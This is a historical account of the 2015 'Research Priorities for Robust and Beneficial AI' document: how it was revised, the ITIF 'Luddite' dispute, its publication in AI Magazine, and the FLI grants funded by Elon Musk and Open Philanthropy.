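The authors also rewrote most of the conclusion. The January document ends with the hope that AI will remain robust and beneficial, "and aligned with human interests", a phrase that resembles the title of MIRI's research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. The authors replaced that sentence with a new ending, in which they reject the description "anti-AI" and say that AI researchers have a duty to make sure AI's impact is beneficial. The article still cites MIRI's agenda twice and discusses the difficulty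 of "aligning the values" of powerful systems with human ones, so removing the phrase was probably not a retreat from MIRI.

### Who called it "anti-AI"?

"Anti-AI" may be the authors' paraphrase rather than a quotation. The best-documented critic of 2015 is Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. On 30 June he debated superintelligence with Russell, Soares and the roboticists Manuela Veloso and Ronald Arkin, at an event described in ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015). He agreed that work on safety precautions should start straight away, but objected to how people talked about the danger. He warned that "doomsday scenarios" might dry up research funding or create a backlash that stopped progress.

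InsideSources quoted him as saying that AI would alleviate poverty and cure diseases, and that the country should double or triple its research. He criticised the other panellists for earlier statements that he thought suggested to policymakers and the media that everyone might die. He also thought the danger was remote. According to CIO's *Will A.I. drive the human race off a cliff*, he expected "incredibly intelligent machines but not intentionality" for a very long time.

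Russell replied at the event that whether AI became a threat depended on what people did, and that there was "not nearly enough work on making sure it isn't a threat". Soares denied that anyone was asking researchers to stop. FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* quotes him complaining that billions of dollars a year went into making AI more capable, but very little time went into the other side of the problem.

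The dispute became harsher on 21 December, when ITIF (2015) published ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award, named after the English workers who smashed mechanical looms. The nominees included "alarmists" who "tout an artificial intelligence apocalypse" and campaigners for a ban on "killer robots". ITIF accused such people of wanting a world "largely free of risk, innovation, or uncontrolled change". The alarmists won the public vote with 27 percent. When it announced the result, ITIF (2016) described the award as a way to highlight the year's worst "anti-technology ideas".

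That is close to "anti-AI", but the December list probably came too late to have prompted the article's new ending. The journal's page for Russell and colleagues gives 31 December as the publication date, ten days after the list appeared, and a printed magazine usually takes longer than that to produce. Russell and colleagues are more likely to have had the June debate in mind, or similar criticism from elsewhere. Some of the hostility may also have come from press coverage. In January, Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) criticized the BBC and the technology site CNET for reporting on the open letter without quoting anyone who had worked on it or on the research document.

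Russell and Tegmark (2015), who co-wrote the article, answered ITIF on Christmas Eve in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*. They wrote that the aim was to keep AI beneficial so that research on it could continue. If the people ITIF had named were Luddites, they argued, then so were Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who had raised similar concerns. They added that biologists and chemists had supported bans on biological and chemical weapons without harming their own fields. In their view, it made sense to start early on the hardest safety questions, which might take decades to answer. They also argued that a serious accident in the meantime could damage public confidence and slow AI far more than talking about the risks.

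They also disputed Atkinson's prediction about funding, writing that AI had attracted more investment than ever during the two years of debate, including a billion-dollar commitment to the new company OpenAI. This is good evidence that the warnings had not yet scared funders away, though funding might have grown even faster without the warnings. Their appeal to the thousands of researchers who had signed FLI's open letters is a weaker argument, because the January letter was so mild that Atkinson, who wanted safety research too, could have agreed with most of it.

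Russell was still answering the same charge four years later. By then Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said that anyone "arguing against AI" was arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnosis. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell asked whether nuclear safety engineers were "against electricity". Atkinson had feared that talk of disaster would lose AI its funding, but Russell pointed out that actual accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, had severely curtailed the growth of the nuclear industry.

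## How did it come to appear in AI Magazine, and how was it used?

The January document had been in use for most of a year by the time the article appeared in *AI Magazine*. FLI had offered it as a guide to applicants for research grants, and the Open Philanthropy Project had read it before adding more than a million dollars to the grant programme. How the text reached the magazine is less well documented.

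### The Winter 2015 issue

"Research Priorities" is the last of the eight articles in *AI Magazine* Vol. 36 No. 4 (2015). Most of the issue was about "cognitive orthoses", roughly AI that supports human thinking in the way a brace supports a limb, and related subjects. The contents page lists two editorials on cognitive orthoses and several articles on subjects such as exoskeletons, rehabilitation robots and teaching software. "Research Priorities" does not seem to belong to that theme.

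The open letter comes first in the issue, under "Letters to the Editor", and a bracketed note directs readers to page 105 for the research priorities document. In the journal's online abstract of the letter by Russell and colleagues, the note still reads "see page X". The staff had evidently decided to print the two texts together before they knew the page numbers.

In a longer note below the letter by Russell and colleagues, the editor reports that nearly 7,000 people had signed "by press time", including many AAAI Fellows as well as film-makers, students and health-care professionals. More than 100 names follow, which the editor describes as the earliest signatories in the order they signed. But colleagues tend to appear together, such as five people from MIRI in a row and then four from FHI, so either they signed at the same time or someone arranged the names. Russell is first, Dewey is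 about halfway down and Tegmark is near the end.

The journal's suggested citation for the letter lists the first ten signatories as its authors, among them Dietterich, Horvitz and DeepMind's three founders. It is easy to mistake for a citation of the article, because the two pieces have the same main title and first author and appeared in the same issue. The signatories endorsed the letter, but the article's only authors are Russell, Dewey and Tegmark.

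The journal dates both texts 31 December 2015. In the preprint of 10 February 2016, Russell and colleagues write that the letter has "over 8,000 signatures in support of the research priorities outlined here". This claim overstates what people signed, since the letter offers the document only as a source of examples. Anyone who signed in January 2015 also had the earlier text, not the revised article.

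### The magazine and its editor

*AI Magazine* is AAAI's official quarterly, and all the society's members receive it. According to its *About the Journal* page, its articles are for readers across the whole field and should keep technical content to a minimum. It is therefore closer to a professional society's magazine than to a journal of new results, and a broad list of research questions suits it well.

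David Leake, a computer scientist at Indiana University, was editor-in-chief of *AI Magazine* when the article came out. Leake (2016), in *After Seventeen Years and 70 Issues*, recalled taking over in spring 1999. His successor, Goel (2016), wrote in *Rethinking AI Magazine* that his own term began with the Winter 2016 issue.

There appears to be no public record of when the authors submitted the article, who reviewed it or what any reviewer said. The journal's page for it gives no submission or acceptance date. Leake thanked the magazine's reviewers in his farewell, so some articles were reviewed, but he did not describe the procedure. MIT's repository lists the article as "PeerReviewed", but this is weak evidence because the same record wrongly lists Dewey as an MIT author and gives the source as "AAAS", a different society.

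AI Magazine does not generally accept articles that have appeared elsewhere "in whole or in part", although its *Submissions* page lets authors explain an exception to the editor. The January document had been online for eleven months, and the authors had revised it only lightly. Leake may have regarded it as a draft, or the rule may have been looser in 2015, since the guidelines on the *Submissions* page include a sample reference from 2017.

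A backlog at the magazine may explain the wait. Leake wrote that more than 40 articles were in production at the end of 2015, the most in the magazine's history. At eight articles an issue, that is more than a year's supply. The authors could also have submitted late.

The magazine has every accepted article professionally copy-edited, and this probably removed the phrase "large sums of money" from the article. The letter on page 3 still includes it, presumably because the staff did not want to alter a statement that thousands of people had signed.

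### AAAI's links to the project

Several of AAAI's leading figures had taken part in the project. Dietterich, AAAI's president, attended the conference and signed the letter second. Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the 2008–09 panel, signed next. All three gave feedback on the document. Rossi, the fifth to sign, co-chaired AAAI's committee on the impact and ethics of AI.

FLI also took the project to AAAI's annual conference in January 2015. According to Conn, Russell spoke there on the long-term future of AI to about 500 people, and Tegmark presented the new grants programme at a workshop on funding.

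None of this shows that AAAI's officers helped get the article published. Dietterich had some say in the magazine's affairs, since Goel thanked Dietterich for helping to recruit him as the next editor, but that doesn't show that Dietterich helped choose articles. AAAI had been interested in the subject since 2008 and many of its Fellows had signed the letter, which could easily have been enough for an editor to want the article.

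### Ten million dollars from Elon Musk

Musk, who had spoken at the Puerto Rico conference, gave FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Conn places the announcement at the end of the conference, but CSER (2015) reported it on 15 January, and Robohub's copy of FLI's announcement, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), has the same date. Musk may have promised the money in San Juan and announced it ten days later.

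Musk cited the letter as his reason for giving the money. FLI's press release of 1 July, reposted by Kumar (2015) in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes him as saying in January, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them and was committing the money that day.

FLI opened applications on 22 January, according to its newsletter. The surviving copy of the January document is marked as updated on 23 January, so the text was apparently still changing when applicants began to consult it. The web page with the call for proposals, FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), is dated December 2015 but must be a reposting. Hibbard, one of the people thanked for feedback on the document, forwarded the call to a mailing list on 6 February (*Request for proposals*, 2015).

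Much of the call comes directly from the January document. It has the same four headings for computer science, the same question about how a self-driving car should weigh injury against damage, and almost the same criteria for judging policies. The call links to the document as a list of suitable topics, but any project that would make AI more robust or beneficial was eligible.

In the call, FLI also set a budget and ranked its priorities, which the drafters had avoided doing in the January document. It expected to spend roughly half the money on computer science, 20 percent on policy, 15 percent on law, ethics and economics, and 15 percent on education. It gave priority to work that would still matter if AI came to "greatly supersede current capabilities", and it did not want projects that ordinary funders would support anyway.

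The call is also more alarming than the letter, which was mild and referred to "pitfalls". People who signed the letter had not signed the call. In the call, FLI warned that machines might replace humans "on the job market and perhaps altogether", and repeated the line from the 2014 newspaper piece that creating AI could be the last big event in human history. FLI also restored the hope of ending war, which the January texts had dropped.

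### Who received the grants?

Initial proposals were due on 1 March and full ones on 17 May. FLI received about 300 applications. In the slides *AI risk*, Krakovna gives the total requested as $100 million. On 1 July FLI announced awards of about $7 million to 37 teams, or about one applicant in eight. Of these awards, 32 were for research projects, four for outreach and one for a research centre.

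Musk's contribution to this $7 million round was capped at $6 million, and Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) records a further $1,186,000. FLI planned to spend the other $4 million of Musk's money later, on whichever areas proved most promising.

The table matches some of the projects with the closest topic in the paper. The matches are approximate.

| Grant holder | Project | Closest topic in the paper |
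|---|---|---|
| Alex Aiken | Verifying mathematical properties of AI systems | Verification |
| Stuart Russell | Value alignment and moral reasoning | Validity: learning human values |
| Owain Evans | Inferring human values | Validity: learning human values |
| Benya Fallenstein, MIRI | Aligning superintelligence with human interests | Long-term verification and validity |
| Tom Dietterich | Detecting and explaining anomalies | Validity: behaviour in new situations |
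| Heather Roff | Keeping weapons under "meaningful human control" | Law and ethics: weapons |
| Michael Webb | Keeping AI's economic effects beneficial | Economics |
| Manuela Veloso | Making AI systems explain their decisions | None |

Most of these projects fit the paper well, but that does not show that the paper inspired them. Russell had worked on inferring preferences since the 1990s, and Fallenstein's project has almost the same title as MIRI's existing agenda. The document may have mattered more as a signal to researchers that such work could get funding. Even so, some applicants told Open Philanthropy that they weren't sure which kinds of research were eligible, despite the document's long list of examples.

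Russell, the paper's first author, received a grant, as did Dietterich, Rossi and Roff, who had all given feedback on the paper. The research centre was a joint project of CSER and FHI, where Dewey worked. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) put the centre's grant at £1 million. Open Philanthropy described Dewey as "highly involved in administering" the competition.

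These overlaps are a reason for caution, but the field was tiny and the call for proposals provided for confidential review by outside experts. Open Philanthropy's staff attended the final panel meeting and thought the panel had judged proposals on quality, without favouring mainstream academics or established AI safety researchers. The staff were not entirely independent either, since Open Philanthropy was paying for some of the grants and they disclosed friendships and past jobs that linked them to Dewey and several applicants.

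### The longer survey

FLI's call also referred applicants to its longer survey of research questions for its "most comprehensive list" of examples. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that worked closely with Open Philanthropy, listed the survey among its sources in August 2015, so FLI must have written it well before January 2016, the date on the survey's web page.

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, by FLI, is based on the January document, not the article. It keeps the sentence about Bayesian quadrature and the phrase about liability being "distributed", both of which were cut or changed in the article.

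The additions are mostly about very capable AI. The January document has a short passage on confining a dangerous system, but the survey has separate sections on software, hardware and psychological containment, on "tripwires" that would detect bad behaviour, and on detecting an intent to deceive. FLI also added a question to the security heading, "How can I prevent unauthorized access?", to match the other three headings.

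### How a second funder read it

Open Philanthropy was investigating the risks of AI when it heard about the Puerto Rico conference. It paused its investigation, sent people to the meeting, and then read the letter and the January document. It published its conclusions through GiveWell in August 2015.

In their review, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), GiveWell's staff quoted the document's passage on superintelligence and loss of control at length. They saw it as a sign that mainstream computer scientists were beginning to take the problem seriously, but were unsure how many signatories had meant to support research on loss of control. They argued that if the signatories had meant to, the danger should be taken more seriously, and that if not, experts were signing statements without engaging with the question, which was also a reason for concern.

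The second half of this argument is weaker than the first. Experts who haven't thought about a danger can't reassure anyone about it, but their inattention isn't evidence that the danger is real. It is better evidence that the subject was neglected, so a funder might achieve a lot with a small amount of money.

Dietterich, a signatory, told the blog Etopia News (2015) that AAAI welcomed the grants, but he objected to the idea that growing capability would be the main cause of losing control of computers. He accepted that it could be the cause in some scenarios, which he thought were worth studying. But he said that ordinary software bugs could have the same effect, and that computers hardened against cyberattacks might be harder to shut down when something went wrong.

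GiveWell's reviewers also found the agenda in FLI's call "very broad, and open to multiple possible interpretations". They added a shorter list of research topics from advisers Jacob Steinhardt (then a doctoral student at Stanford) and Dario Amodei (now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic). The list included learning values, making AI decisions easier to understand, and making systems better at judging how likely they are to be wrong.

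Krakovna still used the January document's four headings after the first grants, in slides from about 2016 that introduced AI safety research and listed newer topics such as "interruptibility" under "control". After writing the agenda and helping to run the competition, Dewey joined Open Philanthropy, where by early 2017 he was the programme officer for risks from advanced AI.
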